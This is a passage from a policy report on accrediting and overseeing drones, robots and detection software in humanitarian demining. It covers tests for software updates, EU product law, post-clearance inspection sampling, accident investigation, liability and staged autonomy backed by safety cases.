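Drone survey could have an operational accreditation separate from the operator's existing licence for non-technical survey. A pilot's licence from an aviation authority shows that someone can fly safely, but not that the team finds mines. Assessors should therefore end the accreditation test by comparing the team's finished map with the recorded positions of the targets.

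Ukraine has made a start on training. A national standard in force since May 2025 introduced a category of drone pilots who detect ordnance, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine officially introduces the specialty of UAV operators*. The standard also sets requirements for training and certifying the operators of demining machines, and covers safety under remote and autonomous control. But someone other than the pilot may examine the drone's photographs, and that analyst's mistakes are at least as dangerous as the pilot's.

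EOD technicians have more detailed competence standards. An international protocol, revised in 2022, sets out the skills for three levels, with specialist modules above them for items such as aerial bombs. A technician who moves a munition with a robot arm should hold the same qualification as one who moves it by hand, because skill in operating a robot does not help anyone judge whether a fuze is safe to disturb. The technician should also pass a test with the robot.

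A blind test result is a better minimum requirement for analysts than a number of training hours, which would be easy to check but would not show that they can find mines. An analyst who finds 59 out of 59 different visible items has demonstrated a detection probability of at least 95% for similar items and photographs. The test should also include many photographs without ordnance, as a real survey would.

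A sharp drone photograph of a mine is sufficient evidence on its own for mapping a hazard. On farmland, where soil or plants may hide mines, drone photographs that show no mines should not be enough on their own to cancel land, even if the operator and the software have passed every test.

One possible exception is an intact concrete runway, where nobody could have buried anything. There, a drone that had detected all 149 targets of each expected type might provide enough evidence by itself. The 2026 land release standard could permit such a decision, since it allows remote sensing for technical survey after a proper trial. The licence should then name the surface and the ordnance, so that nobody relies on the same evidence for the grass beside the runway.

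### When a software update needs a new test

Rules written for mechanical equipment do not fit software well. Under Resolution 271, the applicant must record design changes that could affect whether the product meets the requirements and report them to the institute, which has five days to consider them. The applicant is therefore the first to judge whether a change matters. To renew some certificates, the manufacturer must state that its production technology has not changed, but it can replace a detection model without changing anything in its factory.

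In Ukraine, the institute's list nevertheless has separate certificates for versions of the GCS-200 clearance machine with improved cameras. If a new camera justifies a new certificate, a new software model that selects which objects the operator sees should too.

An authority could make the test depend on what the update changes:

| Change | Minimum check before use |
|---|---|
| Map colours or file format | Check that known targets still appear in the right places |
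| Detection threshold | Rerun stored photographs and approve the new miss and false alarm rates |
| Retrained or replaced model | Rerun stored photographs, then repeat the blind field test |
| Camera, sensor or flight height | Repeat the blind field test |
| Navigation or positioning software | Repeat the coverage test, including a moved reference station |
| Response to a lost link | Repeat the stopping and recovery tests |

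The stored photographs should come from sites that the supplier has never used for training, and the authority should keep the photographs secret. Testers should compare the two versions mine by mine. Suppose the old version finds 180 of 200 mines and the new one finds 186. The new version may have found 14 mines that the old one missed, and missed eight that the old one found. If all eight are the same small plastic type, the update makes the detector worse for any field that contains that type.

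Frequent updates also raise the risk that a system passes by chance, just as repeating a trial does. A version that detects exactly 98% of mines has a 4.9% chance of finding all 149 in a test. If a supplier submits 12 such versions in a year, and the authority tests each on a fresh set of 149 mines, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. A limit of one or two model updates a year would reduce this risk and the cost of testing. Urgent security fixes could still go ahead if they leave the detection model unchanged and pass a shorter check.

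Some operators upload their photographs to a supplier's system, so an update could take effect without anyone on the team installing it. The licence should require the software to print its version and threshold on every map. It should also require the supplier to keep the last approved version available, so that the team can continue with it if a new version fails its test.

A system may need to be re-tested even if its software stays the same, for example when it will face a type of mine that was not in the original trial or move from dry steppe to wet forest.

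### European product law

A robot sold in the European Union must also comply with general product law, chiefly the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230), which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, keep a technical file and apply the CE mark. The regulation excludes machinery designed specifically for military or police purposes, so a supplier with both military and humanitarian customers should state which version it is selling.

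Several of its rules matter for demining robots. A supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely or bring it to a safe state. An independent body must assess any machine-learning system that performs a safety function and can change its own behaviour. Anyone who makes a digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, may take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This could happen to a charity that installs its own navigation software on a purchased robot.

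The EU's AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems. A July 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Finding mines is not one of the listed uses, so software that only marks drone photographs is probably not high-risk. Software that stops a flail when a person comes near might be, because it performs a safety function. The two laws overlap for AI built into machinery, so the supplier should be able to say which requirements of each it has applied.

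Both laws mainly cover harm that the product itself may cause. A CE mark on a flail means the manufacturer declares it safe to operate under EU rules, but it doesn't show how many mines the flail leaves in the soil. The laws do not apply automatically in Ukraine, Cambodia or Angola, though authorities there can require the technical file in a tender. The file's risk assessment and stopping tests would save them some work, but they would still have to test detection and coverage themselves.

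## Checking cleared land and investigating missed items

An accreditation test shows what a system could do that day. Afterwards, a cable can work loose, dust can cover a lens, or a new operator can choose the wrong threshold. The authority and the operator need checks that catch such faults before people walk on the land.

### Daily tests on known targets

IMAS 07.12, the international standard on quality management, requires checks before, during and after use that equipment works, according to GICHD's *Quality management in mine action*. Afghanistan's *Mine Action QA Monitoring and QC Completion Form* (2024) lists a test box among site features. This is normally a small plot with a known target, where deminers test their detectors. A ground robot can drive over a similar plot, and a drone can photograph inert mines near its take-off point.

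The test after use determines whether the day's work is accepted. If a robot finds its test targets at 8 a.m. but misses them at 4 p.m., nobody knows when it failed, so all the ground it covered that day must be treated as unsearched. An extra test at noon would halve the area that has to be searched again.

A daily test with five targets will usually expose a broken sensor but often miss a slightly weakened one. If the detection probability has dropped from 98% to 50%, the machine will miss at least one target in 97% of tests. If it has dropped to 90%, the machine will miss at least one in only 41% of tests. Recording the strength of each signal helps. A target that gave a reading of 100 last week and 70 today still counts as detected, but the drop suggests a fault. A machine that still detects 98% of mines will also miss at least one of the five targets about one day in ten, so a miss should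 lead to a longer test with other targets rather than a repeat with the same five.

### Monitoring visits

In South Sudan, the operator's managers must do a partial assessment of each team every week and a full one every month. An external UNMAS team also visits at least once a month, mainly to check that the internal assessments are accurate, according to the National Mine Action Authority. In Afghanistan, inspectors first visit within a month of a project's start and then at least twice every quarter, according to the *Quality Assurance and Quality Control Process* (2020), a procedure from the country's mine action directorate (DMAC).

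Dropla's drones surveyed 30 hectares a day in their trial. At that rate, a team could cover 600 hectares in a month of 20 working days before anyone from outside saw the system work. The first visit to a new system should therefore take place in the first few days. The inspector can compare the software version and threshold with the licence, watch a function test, and ask for the original data behind a few randomly chosen places on the map.

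### Searching part of the ground again

Inspectors can also search a sample of the finished land. In Lebanon, LMAC says they should do this before the formal handover. South Sudan lets them take random samples during any visit but sets no minimum area. In Afghanistan, they sample if their confidence in the team is medium or low. That confidence depends on the inspector's impression of the team's management and procedures, so a well-run team with a poor detection model could avoid having its land sampled.

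IMAS 09.20, the international standard on inspecting cleared land, gives more precise rules, which GICHD's *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (2012) reprints. Inspectors divide the land into lots and choose random units of one square metre, which they may group into clusters of up to 30. The sample size depends on the size of the lot, the future use of the land and the operator's record. For a lot of 8,000 square metres, the samples are:

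| Future use of the land | Reduced inspection (m²) | Normal inspection (m²) | Tightened inspection (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, wells, homes, schools | 636 | 784 | 1,173 |
| Medium, such as grazing | 444 | 506 | 585 |
| Little used | 334 | 373 | 418 |

Tightened inspection applies to operators without an established record, and authorities may also use it for new and unproven equipment, which includes most robots. The status of IMAS 09.20 is unclear because IMAS 07.12, from 2016, refers readers to IMAS 07.40 for inspection. A contract should therefore state the sample sizes instead of just citing IMAS 09.20.

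These samples are large enough to catch badly cleared land, but they would probably miss a single remaining mine. The standard sets its quality limit at 0.35% of square metres, which is 28 in a lot of 8,000. A sample of 444 square metres has about an 80% chance of including at least one bad square metre if the lot has 28, but only a 5.6% chance if it has one.

Searching a larger share of the land makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose one mine remains in 10,000 square metres, and inspectors search a tenth of the area again with a detection probability of 95%. Then

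chance of finding the mine = 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%

If the authority put the chance of one remaining mine at 10% before sampling, finding nothing in the sample lowers it to 9.1%. If a mine did remain, the inspectors would have to search 53% of the field to have an even chance of finding it.

The same sample is much better at revealing poor work. Suppose the team failed to investigate 50 of the field's 1,000 detector signals. The chance that the inspectors find at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.905⁵⁰, or 99.3%. Inspection can therefore show whether a team followed its procedure but cannot prove that the ground is empty.

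Inspectors need a way to tell whether a signal was investigated. In two of the countries GICHD studied, deminers had to investigate every signal but did not have to remove all the metal, and rain soon erased the traces of their digging. A robot's log could help, because inspectors who get a signal could look up that spot and see whether the robot recorded the signal and who dismissed it.

South Sudan's inspectors must use the same method and detector settings as the team that cleared the land. GICHD describes using the same equipment as normal practice and as fair. It is fair to the operator, but an identical detector will miss the same plastic mines. After a robot has cleared land, inspectors could search half the sample with the robot's type of sensor, to check its work, and half with a different type, to look for mines that the robot's sensor cannot detect.

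### What inspections have found

GICHD's 2012 review covered Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Bosnia, Colombia, Croatia and Jordan, but it labels their results only as Country A to Country F. In five of them, inspectors searched 7.1 million square metres again in 2010, at an estimated cost of $5.9 million. The review reports that they found 5.7 mines, but this figure uses yearly averages for two countries and includes two finds from the sixth country that were not mines. Without those two, the total is at most 3.7 mines, or about one per 190 hectares, at roughly $1.6 million each.

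GICHD concluded that clearance was generally good and that outside inspection added very little confidence. It recommended concentrating inspections on new operators, operators with poor records, and places where teams are more likely to miss mines. *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* (2018) found that the standard's sampling plans are not always the best choice when costs are considered.

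The results are more useful for estimating how many mines a whole programme leaves behind. Country E found nothing on the 326 hectares it sampled in 2010. Assuming its inspectors would have found any mine there, the rate was, with 95% confidence, no more than one mine per 109 hectares. Country A's inspectors found about one per 56 hectares, although some of that ground had received only technical survey. An authority could pool the samples from every field a robot has searched in the same way. To demonstrate the rate of 0.003 mines per hectare in the earlier example, it would have to search about 1,000 hectares again without finding a mine.

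Country F found three missed mines between 2006 and the review. All three lay outside the mine rows, on ground that machines and dogs had processed. The country's inspectors spent 80% of their time where teams had already found mines. Three mines are too few to compare methods, but they are a good reason to sample between and beyond the known rows as well as along them.

Authorities in all six countries wanted to keep inspections, mostly because operators work more carefully when they expect one. This works with human deminers, but a detection model produces the same output whether or not an inspector is coming. With a robot, the prospect of inspection affects only the people who maintain it, set its threshold and review its marks.

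### Mines and accidents that go unreported

People also find mines on land after it has been released. In Country A, they found 58 missed mines and other items between 1998 and 2010 on land that operators had handed over as cleared. Unofficial reports in 2010 put the figure at 83 in Country B. Country C never reported any.

These numbers cannot be used to rank the three programmes, because the review does not give the total area of land each one released, and a farmer who finds a mine may move it to a ditch without reporting it. A country with a good reporting system may therefore look worse than one that keeps no records. The review found very few official statistics on accidents on released land, so its statement that countries without outside inspection do no worse is based largely on a general impression within the sector.

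Records of demining accidents are also incomplete. According to *Accidents and field medical provision*, nobody knows for sure how often accidents happen. States seldom share details of accidents involving their own employees, national laws often restrict access to police and military reports, and many organisations do not follow the international reporting rule. Any breakdown of causes therefore covers only published accidents.

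Robots could widen the gap. The rule requires an investigation when an explosion harms an employee, a visitor or a local resident. If a mine destroys an unmanned vehicle and harms none of these people, the rule does not require one, even if the mine lay in a lane that the vehicle had already recorded as clear. An authority should require a report of every unexpected explosion and every item found on released land, whether or not anyone is hurt.

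### How an investigation works

IMAS 10.60 is the international standard for investigating accidents. Its second edition, from 2020, put more emphasis on evidence and introduced the analysis of causes, as Evans (2021), in *International Mine Action Standard 10.60 Safety & Occupational Health*, explains. It requires three reports:

1. Within minutes, the team on site sends the details needed to get help.
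2. Within 24 hours, the organisation reports the known facts.
3. Within ten days, a lead investigator reports what happened and why.

The operator, the national authority or an independent body can investigate a missed item. After a death or serious injury, the authority or an independent body should ideally do it. If the authority approved the robot, an independent body is the better choice, because the approval itself may have been the mistake.

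Investigators collect and log physical evidence, witness statements and documents. They then look for immediate causes, such as someone's behaviour or conditions at the site, and for underlying causes in the organisation and its management. Evans notes that equipment comes under "worksite conditions" and suggests giving it its own category. A separate category would be valuable for robots, because software faults could otherwise appear in the statistics as problems with the site.

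The standard also defines "likely" as a probability of 75–90% and "possible" as 40–60%, but it has no word for probabilities between 60% and 75%. An investigator who thinks there is a 65% chance that a filter discarded the signal should give the number instead.

Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. Organisations should report them, but the standard does not require it. Many people do not admit to them because they fear the consequences. By this definition, a farmer who finds a live mine on released land and backs away has had a near miss. The mine may give investigators better evidence than an explosion would have, because they can still examine its type, depth and position.

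Suppose this happens on the wheat field. People should stay off the nearby land until someone has assessed the danger. The investigator then checks whether the authority cancelled, reduced or cleared that spot. If it cancelled the land after a survey, the robot may never have searched it. If the mine lies below the required depth, the requirement may have been wrong. If flooding brought the mine there after handover, the search may have been good. Otherwise, the cause is probably in the search.

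### What the robot should record

IMAS 07.12 requires operators to be able to trace each detector and machine to the sites where it worked. Its minimum list does not include software. For a robot, the following records would let an investigator work out which step failed:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Position and height of the sensor or tool, with the estimated error | Whether the machine passed over the mine |
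| Raw sensor data, including signals that the software filtered out | Whether the sensor responded |
| Software version, threshold and filter settings | Whether the team used the approved system |
| Marks, alerts and fault warnings, with times | Whether the software reported the mine or a problem |
| Operator actions, with names and times | Whether someone dismissed a mark, changed a setting or ignored a warning |
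| Results of function tests | When the equipment last worked |

Suppose the position log puts the sensor within 10 centimetres of the farmer's mine, and the raw data contain a weak signal that a filter discarded as scrap. The operator can look for similar discarded signals in the data from every other field where it used that filter, and send deminers to those places. If it had kept only the final map, it would have to search all those fields again. Being able to recheck the raw data is a major advantage over manual clearance, where nobody can replay what a deminer heard.

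The investigator should measure the mine's position independently, because a wrongly placed reference station would make every position in the log wrong. The raw data should also be readable without the manufacturer's help, since the manufacturer has an interest in the result.

South Sudan requires operators to keep records of site visits and inspections for at least five years. That is too short for a robot's data, because mines can stay in the ground for much longer. Those in APOPO's Zimbabwe trial had been there for more than 40 years. Storing the data for longer would cost little, since 10,000 drone photographs at 10 megabytes each take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The authority should keep its own copy in case the operator closes or the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

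### Who is liable

According to GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks*, liability for a missed mine normally follows from a failure to comply with an agreed policy or procedure, not from the miss itself. This is reasonable, because even a system that meets every requirement will leave some mines behind, and few operators would accept the work if they had to pay for each one. But when everyone has followed the rules, an injured farmer may have nobody to claim compensation from.

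GICHD compares the national standards of four countries. Jordan's 2009 standard transfers liability for remaining hazards from the operator to the government once the authority formally accepts the land. Under Laos's 2007 standard, the operator may have to clear the land again, but only if an investigation establishes that it failed to meet the clearance requirements. Any compensation is a matter for national law. Lebanon's 2020 standard does not hold an operator liable if it can document that it made all reasonable effort. Mozambique's 2002 standard places no liability on the authority, so operators remain responsible for their work.

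None of these rules was written with detection software in mind. Suppose a model that searches drone photographs gives a low score to a mine in plain view, so the team never sees a mark. If the team used the approved version at the approved threshold, it has probably not broken any rule. A procedure that said only "use detection software" would be almost impossible to breach. If the procedure specifies the version, the threshold, the permitted ground conditions and the review of unmarked photographs, an investigator can check the log against it.

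There are reasonable arguments for holding each party responsible:

- **The operator** chose the system, decided where to use it, and is the party that the farmer can most easily identify. However, it usually cannot inspect the model, and a small charity may be unable to insure itself against faults in someone else's software.
- **The manufacturer** knows the model best and is the only one that can correct it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But one miss does not show that a detector sold with a 98% detection rate is defective, and a farmer in Angola could probably not rely on the directive anyway.
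- **The state** approved the system, accepted the land and has the treaty obligation to clear it. GICHD also gives states overall responsibility for victims. But if the state always pays, operators and manufacturers lose little by doing poor work.

It would probably be fairest for the state to compensate the farmer promptly and then recover the money from whoever broke the rules. The operator would pay if it had lowered the detector's sensitivity without approval, and the manufacturer would pay if it had replaced the model without notice. If the authority had accepted the land without function test records, the state would bear the cost itself.

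Contracts need to settle this before work starts, including who must hand over data after an accident. GICHD's checklist includes whether an injured person or a family member can see the investigation report. If a robot was involved, they should also be able to have an independent expert examine its logs, because otherwise the only evidence of a breach may belong to the organisations liable for it.

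## Deciding how much autonomy the evidence supports

An authority may have a blind trial report, a licence and a year of inspection records and still not know whether a machine can do a job without anyone searching the area again afterwards. A safety case uses such documents to argue in writing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out the claim, the evidence and assumptions it rests on, and the observations that would invalidate it.

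### A safety case for a drone survey

The claim has to be narrow because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states, "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions". "Our drone finds mines" is too vague to test. According to UNMAS, speakers at a side event at the April 2026 meeting in Geneva warned that exaggerated marketing of AI hides its technical limits. Requiring a precise claim makes such exaggeration harder.

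Suppose an operator wants to release an intact concrete runway after a drone survey alone. The claim might be that the survey reports at least 98% of the items of each of three named munition types, and that no other types are likely to be there. The argument then has four steps:

| Step | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone photographed the whole runway | Flight log; marker boards along the edges appear in the images | The boundary on the map is correct | A missing board or a blank strip |
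| Software and analyst find visible items | All 149 targets of each type found in a blind test on similar concrete | Real items look like the test items | A failed daily test, or an unfamiliar munition |
| Nothing lies under the surface | Inspection of joints, drains and repairs | Nobody has dug up the concrete | A fresh patch or a filled crater |
| Nothing arrived after the flight | Guards' records; date of the last attack | The guards saw everything | A new attack, or a flood that carried items in |

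The operator normally writes the case, and somebody with no interest in the result should try to break it.

Writing down the assumptions also shows where more work would help. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a cautious method, which is to estimate the chance that an assumption holds and treat the system as failing whenever it does not. If the authority is 95% sure that nobody has dug up the runway, a detection rate of 98% counts as only 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%. Improving the detector to 99.9% would raise this to 95%, while confirming that nobody has dug up the runway would raise it to 98%. Spending a day looking for patches in the concrete would therefore help more than installing a better camera.

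The third step fails on the wheat field, and more tests with photographs cannot fix it. Evidence that the farmer has ploughed the field safely for years might, but then the decision would no longer rely on the drone alone.

Suppliers may also offer their record as evidence. If a supplier's last four products all met their requirements and nothing else is known about the supplier, the next product has a five in six chance of meeting its requirements. This figure comes from Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of past products, all successful. Such a record is encouraging, but it cannot replace a trial.

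A proposal that won a GICHD innovation award in 2025 would use a risk model from cybersecurity to combine military records, community reports and past accidents into a figure for residual risk. The model could show exactly where two experts disagree, but so far only a feasibility assessment supports the proposal. Some judgement will remain even with such a model. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that people can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty. The safety case should therefore name the person who made each judgement.

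### What driverless cars can teach

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must show in a safety case that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, and an authority reviews that case, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explained shortly before the vote. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

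Demining could copy this structure, but the monitoring would work much less well. People usually notice a car crash immediately, and Waymo's driverless taxis were open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, so weaknesses in their driving have many chances to show up. Even so, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes widespread debate about the safety of such vehicles. A missed mine can lie unnoticed for decades, so a drone that leaves one in every village could have no recorded failures until somebody steps on one.

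The comparison with a human is also harder because few demining programmes know how many mines their deminers miss. An authority that wants a drone to be "at least as good as the present method" should first test its deminers on the same seeded field.

The driving rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a record of the UN forum's March session published by GlobalAutoRegs. A small mine action authority should be wary of copying this approach, because it may not have the staff to find the weak point in a 200-page safety case, but it can count how many of 149 mines a drone found. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes even the driving rules as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

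### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Some failure rates are too low for any test to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

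Repairing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system whose reliability rose less than fourfold with almost 12 times as much testing. A detection model probably follows a similar pattern, improving last on the rarest mine types.

A perfect record gives little assurance of future reliability. Without other information, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. By the same reasoning, a detector that has found all of 149 mines has an even chance of finding all of the next 150.

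Demining requirements are far less extreme than those for aircraft. By the zero-miss rule, 149 targets are enough for 98% and 748 for 99.6%, so testing enough targets is possible with sufficient money and time. It is harder to find targets that represent the real ones. Testers cannot easily obtain 149 copies of a mine that has rusted in wet clay for 30 years, and they have no copies of a device that nobody has reported yet. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reliability measured in one environment does not predict reliability in another, so testing more targets does not help if they are unrepresentative.

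At one time, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. If a system had to be more reliable than that, it needed a separate safety mechanism. A demining authority could likewise refuse to assume that detection software finds more than 98% of mines, whatever its test score, and require a second layer of search where the standard is higher.

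### When a second layer adds little

Layers are attractive because multiplying two modest failure rates gives a very small one. To show directly that a whole process leaves no more than one mine in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 targets without a miss. Two detectors that each find 90% of mines would together find 99% if their misses were independent, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The general formula is

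share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If ten of 100 mines are buried plastic ones that neither detector can find, and each detector finds the other 90, the second factor is 100%. Together the detectors find 90% of the mines, the same as either one alone.

Two detectors can miss the same mines because some mines are harder for both to find. Suppose 85% of the mines are metal and each detector finds 99% of them, while 15% are plastic and each finds only 39%. Each detector then finds 90% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each type of mine, the two together miss 5.6% of all mines, while multiplying their overall miss rates would predict 1%. A third detector of the same kind would reduce the misses to 3.4%, while multiplication would predict 0.1%.

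Software failures can also be correlated. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Butler and Finelli add that nobody can measure shared failures directly in extremely reliable systems, because they happen too rarely. Mine detectors miss mines often enough for testers to count the shared misses. Both layers search the same seeded field without seeing each other's results, and the testers compare them mine by mine. The results might look like this for 200 mines (the numbers are invented):

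| | Second layer finds it | Second layer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First layer finds it | 172 | 8 |
| First layer misses it | 8 | 12 |

Each layer finds 90% of the mines. If their misses were independent, both layers would miss about 1% of the mines, or about two, but they both missed 12. Together they therefore found 94%, which supports a combined detection probability of at least about 90%. If most of those 12 are one plastic type, the authority knows to look for a different sensor that can detect that type.

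To demonstrate that the two layers together detect 99% of mines, testers need to test 299 mines without both layers missing the same one. They can learn more from fewer mines by burying extra examples of the types that the first layer tends to miss. They must then report results for each type separately, because the overall average no longer represents a real field.

Layers with different detectors can still fail together if they share other inputs, such as a map. If the drone and the deminers use the same wrong boundary, both will skip the same strip. Testers should give one layer a shifted map and see whether the other exposes the mistake.

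### Four stages of release

A new system can take on more responsibility as the evidence grows. The figures in this table are a possible starting point for a drone survey system:

| Stage | What the results may change | Evidence needed to start | When to withdraw the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nothing | Stopping and recovery tests; a first blind trial | It endangers the team, or its software changes without notice |
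| Prioritising survey | The order in which teams visit land | All of 29 visible mines of each expected type found on local ground | Low-ranked land holds as many hazards as high-ranked land |
| Reducing area with follow-on | Which land gets a partial search instead of a full one | All of 149 mines of each type found in the hardest local conditions | The follow-on team finds one mine that the system should have reported |
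| Replacing a step | Whether the old method continues | A test for shared failures; results at least as good as the old method's on the same ground | A missed mine in a random check, or a new type of ordnance |

In shadow running, the system works alongside the existing method, and its results stay sealed until the deminers finish, so each mine they find is a blind test of the system. At seven mines per hectare, finding 149 mines would require clearing about 21 hectares. A team of 50 deminers, each clearing 20 square metres a day, would need about ten months. The programme pays for that clearance anyway, so the main drawback is the wait. Results from one or two minefields are weak evidence of how the system will perform in others, so the test sites should be spread out.

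Using a system to prioritise survey is much less risky than using it to release land, because a wrong ranking delays a visit but does not cause mined land to be declared safe. UNMAS reports that Ukraine based part of its 2026 demining plan on GRIT, an automated prioritisation tool. However, a field that ranks last every year may never get a visit. The authority should set a maximum wait and send teams to some low-ranked fields at random.

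Once the system is used to reduce the area that gets a full search, a single missed mine is enough reason to stop using it this way. If the follow-on team searches a random quarter of the land and finds one mine, about three more probably lie in the rest. The authority should then re-search all land released using the same software version.

A robot should not replace a deminer at a step just because their average miss rates are equal. Littlewood and Strigini note that the risk of a new alarm system is easy to assess only if it behaves almost exactly like the old one. A drone and a deminer might each miss 5% of mines, but if the drone's misses are all one small type that children pick up, replacing the deminer makes the land more dangerous.

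After an update, a programme can move a system back a stage until it passes its tests again. The programme must also be able to withdraw the system, so it must keep enough deminers to take the work back. Alex Nikulin, a researcher at Binghamton University, told the GICHD's 2025 conference that it was important to be able to stop what does not work.

### The cost of waiting

Withholding autonomy also harms people when it slows clearance. Nearly four in ten people injured by explosive ordnance in poor settings die, according to research by Stacey Pizzino of the University of Queensland that UNMAS summarises. People also lose food and income when they cannot farm their land. By October 2025, more than 3,500 hectares released in two Ukrainian regions had produced the equivalent of about five million loaves of bread, and sunflower crops could repay the cost of clearance within a year.

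Existing methods also miss mines. In Gaal's trials, for example, metal detectors missed PMA-2 mines. Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk because human surgeons often fail. It would be unreasonable to require a drone to be perfect when the method it would replace is far from it.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. A programme has 1,000 hectares with an average of one mine per hectare, unevenly spread. A slow method clears 100 hectares a year and misses 1% of the mines, while a fast one clears 300 and misses 5%. Both clear the land in random order. A third option uses the slow method but starts with the half of the land that holds 90% of the mines. The table shows mine-years over ten years, where a mine-year is one mine in the ground for one year.

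| Method | Mine-years on land awaiting clearance | Mine-years on released land | Mines left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Fast | 1,667 | 417 | 50 |
| Slow, most dangerous half first | 3,000 | 70 | 10 |

The fast method removes 3,333 mine-years from land awaiting clearance and adds 367 on released land. Over ten years it is safer unless a mine on released land is more than about nine times as dangerous as one on land people know is suspect. It could be, because people avoid marked ground but plough, build and let children play on ground an authority has declared safe. Over 30 years the threshold falls to about three, because the extra 40 mines remain in the ground.

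The argument for speed is therefore strongest where people already use suspected land because they have no alternative, which may be true of many returning families in Syria. It is much weaker where people can stay away for another year. It is also weaker if the fast method's misses are all one type or if the 5% figure comes from a test on easier ground, because the true figure could be far higher.

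Better prioritisation alone removes 2,000 mine-years from the waiting land without leaving any more mines behind. An authority under pressure can get this benefit early, while it is still gathering the evidence for releasing land. Fondation Suisse de Déminage told the GICHD conference that importing an ordinary drone and its sensors can take two to three years, so testing may not be the main cause of delay, and faster customs clearance could save more time than skipping a trial.
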